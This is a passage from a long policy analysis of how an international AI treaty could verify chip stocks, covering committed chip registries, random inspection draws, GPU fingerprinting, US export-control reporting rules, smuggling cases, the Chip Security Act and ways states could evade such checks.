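Shavit's guarantee for the 771 checks applies to runs that reach twice the limit, because a hash saved before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation. The owner could still have stopped in time. To detect a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations with the same confidence, inspectors would have to halve H and make about twice as many checks.

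Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps an owner avoid detection, because the run then spans more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculated that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. A government could cheat more effectively by having several companies each contribute a few chips. Inspectors would then have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That was more than five times the number of chips in 2022. Finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would require roughly 232,000 chip checks a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

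These figures date from 2023, so they don't show how many inspectors would be needed today. There is no reliable count to replace the ten million. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote only that there were "millions" of AI-relevant chips and that public estimates were often very uncertain. Newer chips are also faster, so it makes more sense to measure the stock by its total computing power. Shavit's ten million chips were equal to 30 million H100s. If the world had the equivalent of 60 million H100s, catching the same run would take about 464 inspectors.

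The number of inspectors depends just as much on the limit. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If a treaty raised its limit tenfold to keep up, it would need about 46 inspectors instead of 464. It would need more than 464 if it instead lowered the limit because developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

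The formula also depends on logging firmware, which Ansari says still needs research and development. Inspectors could start checking serial numbers without the firmware, but they would learn only that a chip was present, not how it had been used.

### A draw that neither side controls

If the owner chose the sample, it would choose chips that it could produce. If the inspectors chose, they could keep returning to the data centre where a rival trained its most secret models and claim that it was chance. Commitments let two governments make the draw together:

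1. The owner publishes a root over a numbered list of its chips.
2. Each government picks a long random number and publishes a hash of it.
3. Both governments reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against its hash.
4. They hash the two numbers together to get a seed, then hash the seed with 1, 2, 3 and so on to get as many list positions as they need.

Each government has to fix its number before it sees the other's, so neither can steer the result. The draw is random even if only one of them picked its number at random. Whichever government reveals its number last can calculate the sample before revealing and refuse to continue if the sample looks bad, so a treaty should count a refusal as a failed inspection.

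The owner has to publish its root before the draw. Otherwise it could number its chips afterwards and put the missing ones at positions that the draw had not selected.

Padding makes this harder. If a batch has 1,125 chips and 1,048,576 leaves, inspectors need an average of 932 draws to hit a real chip. A sum tree avoids the problem because they can draw a unit of computing power instead of a leaf. In the earlier example, chips A and B have 10 units each, C has 25, and the filler leaf has none, for a total of 45. Suppose the draw gives 32. The left half of the tree has 20 units, so unit 32 is the twelfth in the right half and belongs to chip C. The draw can never land on the filler leaf, and a powerful chip is more likely to come up than a weak one. But the owner has to reveal some of the totals inside the tree.

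Inspectors should arrive soon after the draw, because an owner with a week's notice could bring missing chips back. Shavit would let owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres send the selected chips to a neutral site, but a dishonest owner could use the shipping time to retrieve missing chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that FlexHEG devices record when they are off and that owners explain the gaps. They intend this to reveal tampering, but it could also help expose a chip that had spent three days in transit.

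### Chips that were never on the list

Inspectors who draw chips from the list can never select one that the foundry left off it, such as one of the 20,000 in the earlier example of a secret data centre. To find unlisted chips, they have to pick machines at random in a data centre, read the chips' identifiers, and ask the registry for each chip's record or an absence proof. If 5% of the chips in a building are unlisted, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Accountants checking a warehouse also work in both directions, tracing some entries in the books to goods on the shelves and checking that other goods on the shelves were recorded.

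Inspectors can match chips to the list only in buildings they know about and can enter. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also register and inspect chip factories, since every new chip has to pass through one. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres, for example by studying satellite images of unexplained buildings or noticing when AI researchers suddenly change their habits. The agencies could compare their findings with the registry, but they couldn't use it to work out where to look.

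### Whether it is the same chip

When an inspector asks for chip 51,938, the owner might have sold it and put another in its place. Reading the ECID catches a careless substitution, but someone who knows the ECID could build a device that reports the same number.

A device key is harder to imitate. According to Ansari, the manufacturer fuses secret keys into each Nvidia H100. The chip can use such a key to sign messages. If the foundry included the matching public key in the chip's committed record, the inspector could send the chip a new random number and check its signature. A recording of an earlier answer would not work, because the number is different each time. The inspector could do this remotely, and the delay before the reply would limit how far away the chip could be.

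But if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place while the real chip is somewhere else. An owner has physical access to a chip for years, and people with enough skill and equipment can defeat its built-in protections. Scher and Thiergart think existing AI chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recognise a chip by its silicon. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, even if they have the same design. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a program that makes the processing units inside a chip race to increase a shared counter. Small differences between chips affect which unit increases it first, and the order over many rounds serves as the chip's fingerprint. The program also takes a starting number, called a seed, that changes the race,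 so an owner can't record one answer and reuse it.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as references and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified the chip every time. Each run took about 2.9 seconds.

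Two smaller studies also support the idea. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40 chips by how long each of their processing units takes to reach shared memory. The averages were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across the chips differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that a similar fingerprint stayed stable under heavy load. That test used one chip from each of two product lines, so it can't show that the method separates chips of the same model.

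Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic, which could reveal that an owner had substituted an older model but not that the owner had swapped one H100 for another.

The H200 results are promising but far from enough for a treaty. With an error rate of 1.2%, an honest owner would fail three or four of 299 checks. Using two runs eliminated the errors in the test, but so few chips were tested that the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Tee and Happel note that they have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. They also haven't shown that an adversary couldn't simulate a chip well enough to fake its responses.

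The program's running time is another difficulty if inspectors want to use the fingerprint to check a chip's location remotely, though not if they are next to the chip. A signal travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If an owner found a way to run the 2.9-second program 1% faster, they would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip more than 4,000 kilometres further away without delaying the reply.

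A registry could commit to fingerprints, but it would need a different method than for identifiers, because two measurements of one chip are never quite identical and their hashes would not match. The foundry would have to store the original measurements, include a salted hash of them in the chip's record, and reveal the measurements and salt at the inspection. The inspector would then judge whether the new measurement was close enough to the originals. The foundry would also need a fresh seed for every future check. Preparing 100 seeds with eight runs each would take about 39 minutes per chip.

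In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for MIRI, Naci Cankaya argues that cameras, sensors or guards should watch the hardware, and inspectors should check random samples of it, in addition to using device keys, physical fingerprints and tamper-evident seals. He thinks researchers are unlikely to solve tamper detection against the most capable states soon, if ever.

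He reasons that a state can practise an attack in secret on its own copies of the equipment until it works reliably. If several kinds of protection are in place, the state has to defeat all of them every time. A single failure could expose a state that wants to appear compliant.

Cankaya also warns that inspectors can't tell from a failed technical check alone why it failed. If a fingerprint no longer matches, the owner may have swapped the chip, but the chip may also have aged or the software may have a bug. The checks won't deter cheats who can blame every mismatch on a fault, and the treaty will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating. He therefore wants the parties to test the system for false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree in advance on how they would investigate a failed check.

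## What is recorded about AI chips in 2026

Random inspection needs a list that the owner can't revise after the draw. As of December 2026, no foundry, chip designer or government seems to have published a root for such a list. Companies and governments do keep other records about AI chips, and American law is adding more. Two cases of diversion help show how much a commitment to such records would achieve.

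### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. American export rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. The die matched a design that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was allegedly a front for Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Analysts' estimates of the number of dies TSMC made range from about two million to three million.

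Suppose TSMC had already been publishing daily roots:

1. TSMC tests a die, records its ECID, the design, the packaging company and Sophgo as the customer, and publishes the root that evening.
2. Investigators take the die out of Huawei's processor and read its ECID.
3. TSMC opens the record. The hashes lead to the published root, the ECID matches, and the customer is Sophgo.

Every check succeeds because the entry is accurate, and Sophgo did place the order. But TSMC would have had only Sophgo's word about who the dies were for, so searching the whole list for Huawei would have found nothing.

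The second step might also have failed, because the designer decides whether a chip has an ECID, and a front company has a good reason to order chips without one. TSMC could then only match the design, as it did in 2024, which identifies the customer but not the lot or the date.

A commitment would have been more useful after the discovery, when TSMC faced questions about how much it had sold and had a reason to give a low figure. With committed records, it could have proved the number of dies, which outsiders could only estimate, with results a million apart. The proof would have to cover every record on the list, because otherwise TSMC could open some of the Sophgo entries and withhold the rest. Nothing suggests that TSMC altered its records, and a commitment would have helped it show that it hadn't.

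### The chips that left as "adapters"

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a smuggling network. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips under false papers. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. In related charges, prosecutors alleged that straw buyers lied about who the chips were for, that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and that the shipping papers listed the goods as ordinary parts such as adapters.

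| Stage | What went into the papers | What a committed production record would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Correct entries, with Nvidia as the customer | Proof of when TSMC listed the die |
| Sale | A false statement about the final user | Nothing, because the sale happens after production |
| Relabelling | An invented brand | The ECID inside the chip would still lead to the real record |
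| Export | A false description of the goods | Nothing, because the shipping papers give no ECID to look up |
| Arrival in China | Nothing that investigators can see | Nothing until somebody reads the chip |

A customs officer who already suspected a box could have discovered that the new label was false by reading a chip's ECID. TSMC's record would then have led the officer to Nvidia and the packaging company. To identify the straw buyer, the officer would also have needed a record of each sale, listed by chip.

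An ordinary database would have served the officer just as well. The smugglers lied when the papers were first filled in, so they did not need to alter an old entry. If the straw buyer had signed a statement about the final user and the seller had committed to it, the buyer could not later claim that the seller had rewritten it. That would help a prosecutor but would not have stopped the shipment.

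In both cases, somebody had to find out who the customer really was, which is the problem that recent American rules try to address.

### What foundries and exporters have to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, tightened the checks on chip designers three months after the Huawei discovery. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) was meant to help foundries and the companies that package and test chips comply with the controls. Both have to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips subject to the controls. According to a later notice (BIS, 2026), the rule gave them three ways to overcome that presumption, which involve approved designers, approved packaging and test companies, and designers that meet the criteria for being "authorized".

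The foundry also has to send BIS a quarterly report on the AI chips it makes for authorized designers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators” producing “applicable advanced logic integrated circuits”* (2025), the report includes the designer's name, the product names, the quantity of chips sold, and a form with the foundry's checks on the customer. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and the foundry may email it. The foundry may leave out sales to designers that are both authorized and on BIS's approved list. Nvidia is on the approved list, so the reports may omit a large share of the world's AI chips.

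These reports give only one government a record of some figures that the foundry cannot alter. Suppose a foundry reports 40,000 chips for a quarter, and an insider later deletes 500 of them from its database. BIS could notice that the database now has 39,500. If the insider instead changed the ECIDs of those 500 chips, the total would still be 40,000 and the report would not reveal the change. A root over the individual records would expose both changes.

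The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires exporters to report serial numbers for some other goods. Under the version of its *Special Reporting and Notification* in force in December 2025, a company that exports 101 thermal imaging cameras of a certain type to Germany without an individual licence must report each camera's serial number, if it has one. Exporters of some high-performance computers must also report serial numbers. A foundry that sells 100,000 AI chips to one designer reports only the quantity of each product.

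The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires foundries, among other companies, to check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, foundries and packaging and test companies now need a licence to transfer certain AI chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Designers can be authorized only if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, which do not include China.

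A company like Sophgo could not get around this rule by ordering openly from China, but it might set up a designer in Taiwan and hide who owned it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises foundries to check both where the designer is and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. If those checks fail to reveal the real owner, the front company's name goes into the production record, and a commitment fixes it there.

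### Records of who uses a chip

The November rule also covers chips that never go to China. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's similar estimate of 750.

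A chip registry would not detect a breach of this rule. If a data centre in Brazil rents 1,000 H100s to a bank and later rents the same chips to a Chinese AI company, their owner and location stay the same. But according to the National Law Review, the data centre may now need a licence for chips it installed years ago. The evidence of a breach is in its customer records, and exporters have to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Holland & Knight's lawyers write that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

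Data centres and exporters could also use commitments for these records. BIS claims that its older controls already covered chips that a Chinese company bought through an intermediary, and chips where such a company used most of the computing power remotely. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that broke those controls to report themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls such claims about past deals "contestable". Whether or not BIS is right, a company that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024 now has a reason to alter its old customer list, and there is no root that would reveal the change.

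The closest thing to a new sales record is a monthly report on exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies in these countries can receive chips without the new licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The National Law Review lists the report's contents as the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, with no mention of serial numbers.

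Suppose an American company reports 5,000 chips at a site in Malaysia and 5,000 at another in Thailand, then secretly sells 1,000 chips from the Thai site. If inspectors visit Malaysia first and Thailand a month later, the company could move 1,000 chips from Malaysia to Thailand between the visits, and the inspectors would count 5,000 at each site. Inspectors with a committed list of serial numbers would find that 1,000 of the chips in Thailand were listed at the Malaysian site.

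Malaysia may provide a second source for such checks. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. In a July 2025 directive, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) had already threatened legal action against anyone who falsely declares advanced AI chips or evades the permit rules. An exporter that changed its own figures would then risk contradicting the buyer's declaration in Malaysia.

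Companies do not have to keep most of these records for long. American export rules generally require them to keep records for five years, so a company could lawfully destroy its papers on a 2026 sale in 2032. A treaty that depended on old records would have to extend that period.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require companies to secure exported AI chips against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

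Reports differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a press release from the Act's supporters in Congress, describes location verification as mandatory. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that companies export. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site,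 so Commerce could choose audits instead of signals from the chip. If the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026, the department will have until the end of 2027.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a fair reading, although Commerce could still make the audits unannounced. The March text that Rehman quotes also doesn't specify who finalizes the inventory or when. An owner who writes the list on the morning of the audit can leave out missing chips. Commerce could prevent this by having exporters commit to the serial numbers when they ship the chips, and by requiring auditors to draw their sample from that list.

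The Act would also produce records of suspected diversion. Chipmakers would have to pass on credible information about it, according to Asianet Newsable. A company might want to hide a warning it ignored, so it would make sense to timestamp each one. An employee who sent a warning could get the timestamp by submitting a hash of it to an outside service, without revealing its contents.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

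Nvidia already offers software that could supply some of this evidence. In December 2025, it announced the monitoring service behind Fleet Intelligence, which is optional and installed by customers themselves. A program on each server reads the state of its chips, including their power use, temperature, errors and software configuration, and sends the data to a portal that Nvidia hosts. Customers can use the portal to view their machines by location or group and generate reports. Nvidia described the program as read-only, meaning it can read a chip's state but not shut the chip down.

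During attestation, a chip signs measurements of its firmware with its built-in key, and a verifier compares them with the values Nvidia expects. A valid reply shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. It does not give the chip's location, which Nvidia would have to estimate from the delay in the reply.

An American auditor who relied on the portal would depend on both Nvidia and its customer, because the customer decides which machines to enrol and Nvidia holds the data. Smugglers would not enrol at all. If Nvidia kept each chip's signed answers, an auditor could detect a changed answer, because the signature would no longer match, but not a deleted one. Nvidia could make deletions detectable by publishing a daily root over all the answers it received, so that customers could check that their own were included.

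The records differ in who could change them without outsiders noticing. Nobody seems to have published a commitment to any of them.

| Record | Who holds it | What it covers | Who could alter it unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production record | The foundry | Probably every die | An insider or government with access to the database |
| Quarterly foundry report | The foundry and BIS | Quantities by designer and product | The foundry and BIS together |
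| Monthly export report | The exporter and BIS | Parties, products and quantities | The exporter and BIS together |
| Checks on data-centre customers | The data centre, with information passed to exporters | Who uses the chips, and who owns those users | The data centre, until an exporter has a copy |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia | Machines that customers enrol | Nvidia, at least by deleting entries |

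The two reports to BIS are the hardest for a company to change alone. They are also the least useful to China, which would have to trust an American agency's copy. A foundry could improve on this immediately by publishing a salted hash of each quarterly report on the day it sends the report to BIS. The four hashes would total 128 bytes a year. If BIS later changed its copy, the copy would no longer match the published hash.

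### Objections to tracking

The chip industry's main public objection is that tracking may not work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted differently in private. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

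Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, but its own monitoring service makes it hard to argue that a chip cannot report back at all. It is less certain that the report would withstand a determined attempt to fake it, and Foster's remark does not settle that. The Act partly avoids the problem because the March text calls only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law.

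Another objection concerns security. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building back doors or kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments, and China's internet regulator questioned the company that summer about possible back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Supporters can reply that a location check needs only a signed answer from the chip, not a way to switch it off. Leaving out the kill switch removes the worst danger, but any program that reports to an outside server can have bugs and may tell the server's operator more than the chip's owner would like. On-site audits avoid this risk but require owners to let outsiders into their data centres.

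Most of the compliance work also falls on lawful companies, because smugglers ignore the paperwork that an honest cloud company has to hire people to do. Holland & Knight expects the November rule to significantly burden designers, foundries, test companies, exporters and data centres, and the Act would add to that burden. The committee made some allowance for this, according to ZDNet Korea. Companies could count some of their existing security practices, and the Commerce Secretary could waive parts of the rules that would harm American competitiveness. But a generous waiver would weaken the Act, and existing practices did not stop the December 2025 network.

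Most of these objections do not apply to a registry that publishes only roots. The hash functions are decades old and widely tested, so feasibility depends on whether the foundry has good data. The chip needs no new hardware or software and sends no signal, so the registry gives hackers no way into it. Foreign buyers also have less reason to choose Chinese chips instead, because nobody can use a root to find or disable a chip.

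The foundry still has to clean up its records and guard the salts. This work falls on a few foundries and designers rather than on every buyer, at least until the registry also tracks resales. Distributors and second-hand dealers would then have to report each chip by its identifier, and they could fairly complain about the paperwork, as exporters do now.

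## What governments and operators could still do

Publishing roots would cost a foundry little, but the foundry could still cheat, and its government could force it to. The table lists eight ways to interfere with a committed chip registry. The commitment prevents none of them, although it exposes several.

| Interference | Effect of the commitment | Best countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
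| Changing a record after publication | Detected when somebody opens the record | Witnesses in rival countries, and buyers who keep their proofs | Very low |
| Changing a record before publication | Untouched | Hourly timestamps, and a matching list from the chip's designer | Low, but two companies have to guard salts |
| Leaving chips out | Untouched | Spot checks where finished chips leave the packaging plant | Resident inspectors |
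| Listing chips that do not exist | Untouched before publication, detected afterwards | The buyer's signature in every record | Buyers have to guard signing keys |
| Deleting the records or salts | Detected when the foundry can't open a record | Encrypted copies in several countries | The foundry loses sole control of its records |
| Refusing to open a record | Detected | The same copies, which foreign custodians can open | Customers' trade secrets depend on the custodians |
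| Opening records secretly to the host state | Untouched | Deleting old readable records and keeping only the encrypted copies | The foundry loses data it may need, and nobody can check that it deleted them |
| Stopping publication | Detected within a day | Buyers who refuse chips without a proof | Slower deliveries |

Outsiders can detect a change to a published record unless a split view has given them different roots. A change made during the exposure window leaves no trace in the tree, but it may contradict the designer's list if the designer commits to one on the same day. If the foundry leaves a chip out, there is no record to open.

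### Chips left off the list

nacicankaya says the objection that TSMC's original record could be false seems contrived, and asks how many steps ahead a secret AI project could realistically be.

The evidence mostly supports nacicankaya on chips that TSMC has already made. A government that wanted a secret data centre in 2023 could have bought ordinary chips through a contractor. TSMC's record would then be accurate but would not name the real owner.

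TSMC also had little spare capacity for secret orders. Most high-end AI chips need CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting processor dies and memory on a shared base. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of the CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. If each packaging wafer holds 16 large processors, the remaining supply was enough for only about 50,000 of them. But Epoch's figures for single quarters are uncertain, and the four companies' share fell to between 83% and 86% later in 2025.

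For chips that TSMC makes after governments know about the scheme, the argument depends on somebody noticing and speaking up.

The only people who need to know that 20,000 extra chips are being hidden may be the few who keep the order out of the registry. Workers who test and package the chips might see only an ordinary order with a code name. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that somebody reports it within five years is 26% with three people, 64% with ten, and nearly 100% with 100. The real chances may be lower because a government would choose loyal people.

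Researchers differ on how far to rely on whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, including for claims about chip production. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

Inspectors could rely less on whistleblowers if they checked chips at the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting or continuously monitoring chip factories to find out how many chips they make and what kind. Aarne and Petrie propose a useful sampling rate for a different purpose, detecting tampering. They would test about one in 1,000 finished security processors, which would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time.

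Randomly checking one chip in 1,000 would work well for a registry. Suppose a packaging plant ships six million AI processors a year. Inspectors at the exit would pick about 16 a day, read each one's ECID and ask the foundry for an inclusion proof. If 20,000 unlisted processors left by the same exit, the chance that inspectors would pick none of them is 0.999^20,000, or about one in 500 million.

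Inspectors should accept a proof only if it leads to a root published before they picked the processor. Otherwise, the foundry could wait to see which processors the inspectors chose and add only those to that day's batch. This rule wouldn't burden an honest foundry, which lists each die at wafer test, weeks before the finished processor leaves the packaging plant.

The foundry could still send secret processors out by another exit or package them somewhere else. To catch that, inspectors would have to compare the registry's total with the materials that went into the chips.

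### Comparing the total with the materials

An AI processor needs logic dies, advanced packaging and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The number of processors on the list should match the amounts of all three that the factories used.

Suppose a foundry makes one model of processor, with two large dies and eight memory stacks, and opens a total of 5.6 million for the year. Outside analysts estimate the materials as follows:

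| Material | Calculation | Processors | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging wafers | 400,000 wafers × 16 processors × 95% yield | 6.08 million | ±12%, or 0.70 million |
| Memory stacks | 50 million stacks ÷ 8 per processor × 95% yield | 5.94 million | ±10%, or 0.62 million |
| Logic wafers | 285,000 wafers × 22.5 pairs of working dies × 95% yield | 6.09 million | ±23%, or 1.4 million |

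The 95% is the share of processors that survive packaging. The margins assume analysts know the number of wafers or stacks to within 10%, the number of processors per packaging wafer to within 5%, and the packaging yield to within 3%. If these errors are independent, the margin for packaging wafers is √(10² + 5² + 3²), or about 12%. Logic wafers have a wider margin because analysts also have to estimate what share of dies work. Epoch puts that share at 50% to 85% for advanced chips, so the calculation allows for a further 20% error.

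A 10% error in the number of wafers is realistic. Epoch's estimates of how many of its most advanced wafers TSMC made in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm. For Google's chips, Epoch estimated 81,000 packaging wafers and JP Morgan estimated 96,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include other companies' chips.

The packaging and memory estimates average 6.0 million processors, with a margin of about 0.5 million. The foundry's total of 5.6 million is within that margin, so the foundry could have left 400,000 processors off its list without the analysts being able to prove it.

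Inspectors inside the factories could cut the margin of error to about 60,000 processors if they counted every wafer and stack and knew the packaging yield to within 1%. They would then notice 400,000 unlisted processors but not 20,000. To detect 20,000, they would also have to count the failed packages and the stacks still in storage. Every stack that entered the plant should be in a finished processor, in the scrap or in storage, so 20,000 unlisted processors would leave 160,000 stacks unaccounted for.

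Counting packaging and memory reveals more than counting logic wafers. In an analysis of 2025 production, Epoch AI found that the four American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other logic dies go into products such as phones. The 20,000 processors would need about 940 logic wafers, or one in 4,000 of the advanced wafers made that year, and about 1,300 packaging wafers, or one in 500.

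The memory count is also the only one that TSMC can't falsify by itself. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes both the logic wafers and the CoWoS packages, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. If TSMC used more memory than its list could explain, the memory makers' sales records would reveal it. But China may not trust those records either, because Micron is American and the other two companies are South Korean. A secret American project could ask Micron to omit the HBM it supplied from its sales records.

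### Chips from other foundries

TSMC's list leaves out chips from other foundries, including those that SMIC makes for Huawei. Epoch assumes TSMC has 85% to 95% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic wafers.

The number of AI chips missing from public view is hard to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

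Probably nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide, and this will probably remain true for the coming years. SMIC's known factories are a more immediate problem, because foreign inspectors can't count the chips they make.

The best solution would be for SMIC to publish roots on the same schedule as TSMC and admit inspectors to its packaging plants. The roots would reveal nothing about SMIC's output, but the inspections might, and China would probably demand the same access to TSMC and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten's system would halt production at any factory the parties can't track. That would be a strong incentive to cooperate, but China would have to accept the rule first.

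Without access, analysts would have to estimate Chinese production from materials. They have had some success with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch could not attribute 36% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four American designers. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about seven million stacks in December alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that shipment would have been enough for up to 1.75 million of those chips.

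The estimate gives an upper limit on how many chips China could make from those stacks, but it doesn't show when China would make them. Analysts would also have to add any HBM that China produced itself.

Leaving one country's foundries out would weaken the whole agreement. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the violation that others are least likely to detect. If TSMC's list were perfect and SMIC had none, China could build a secret data centre from SMIC's chips.

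Baker and colleagues distinguish between searching for undeclared clusters inside known data centres and searching for them at separate sites. They consider a chip registry helpful but not strictly necessary for declaring who owns AI hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that owners could hide chips inside known data centres among declared servers, in secret rooms or in areas said to contain none, and could move them during an inspection. Random ECID checks would find unlisted chips among the declared servers, but inspectors need cameras and access to the whole building to find chips hidden elsewhere in it.

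Separate sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tries to hide them. A cluster of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container without distinctive cooling equipment. Inspectors can't rule out a deliberately concealed data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A secret data centre with 20,000 chips falls within that range, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the chips at the factory.

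Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Verification would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They think satellite images and intelligence can show the broad outline of another country's investment in computing and power, but can't reliably show what its computers are doing. They also list the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges. A country can prove that a chip is on its list by opening that chip's record, but opening records can't prove that it has no unlisted chips.

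### Chips that do not exist

A record keeper can also add chips that nobody made. Suppose a treaty requires the United States and China to halve their stocks of AI chips. A country with one million chips could list 1.2 million and claim to scrap 600,000, including 200,000 that never existed. It would keep 600,000 real chips instead of 500,000. Reading each chip's ECID at the recycler's, as with chip passports, would prevent this.

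A government could also incriminate a rival by having nonexistent chips recorded. If an American agency pressed TSMC to record 50,000 such chips as sold to a Chinese company, China would later be unable to present them and would seem to be hiding them. Checking the materials might not expose the lie, because 50,000 processors is within the margin of error even for inspectors inside the factories.

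Joint signatures at the time of sale would also protect buyers. When a company received its chips, it would sign a list of their ECIDs, and the registry would record the sale in that day's batch. An entry without the buyer's signature would not count as evidence against the buyer. The buyer would have to protect its signing key, because anyone who stole it could accept chips in the buyer's name.

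### What an owner can disprove

A commitment also protects owners from entries that an agency invents later. Suppose a company in Brazil bought 2,000 processors in March 2026. In 2029, an export-control agency accuses it of buying 2,500 and smuggling 500 to China, and produces a registry entry for the extra sale.

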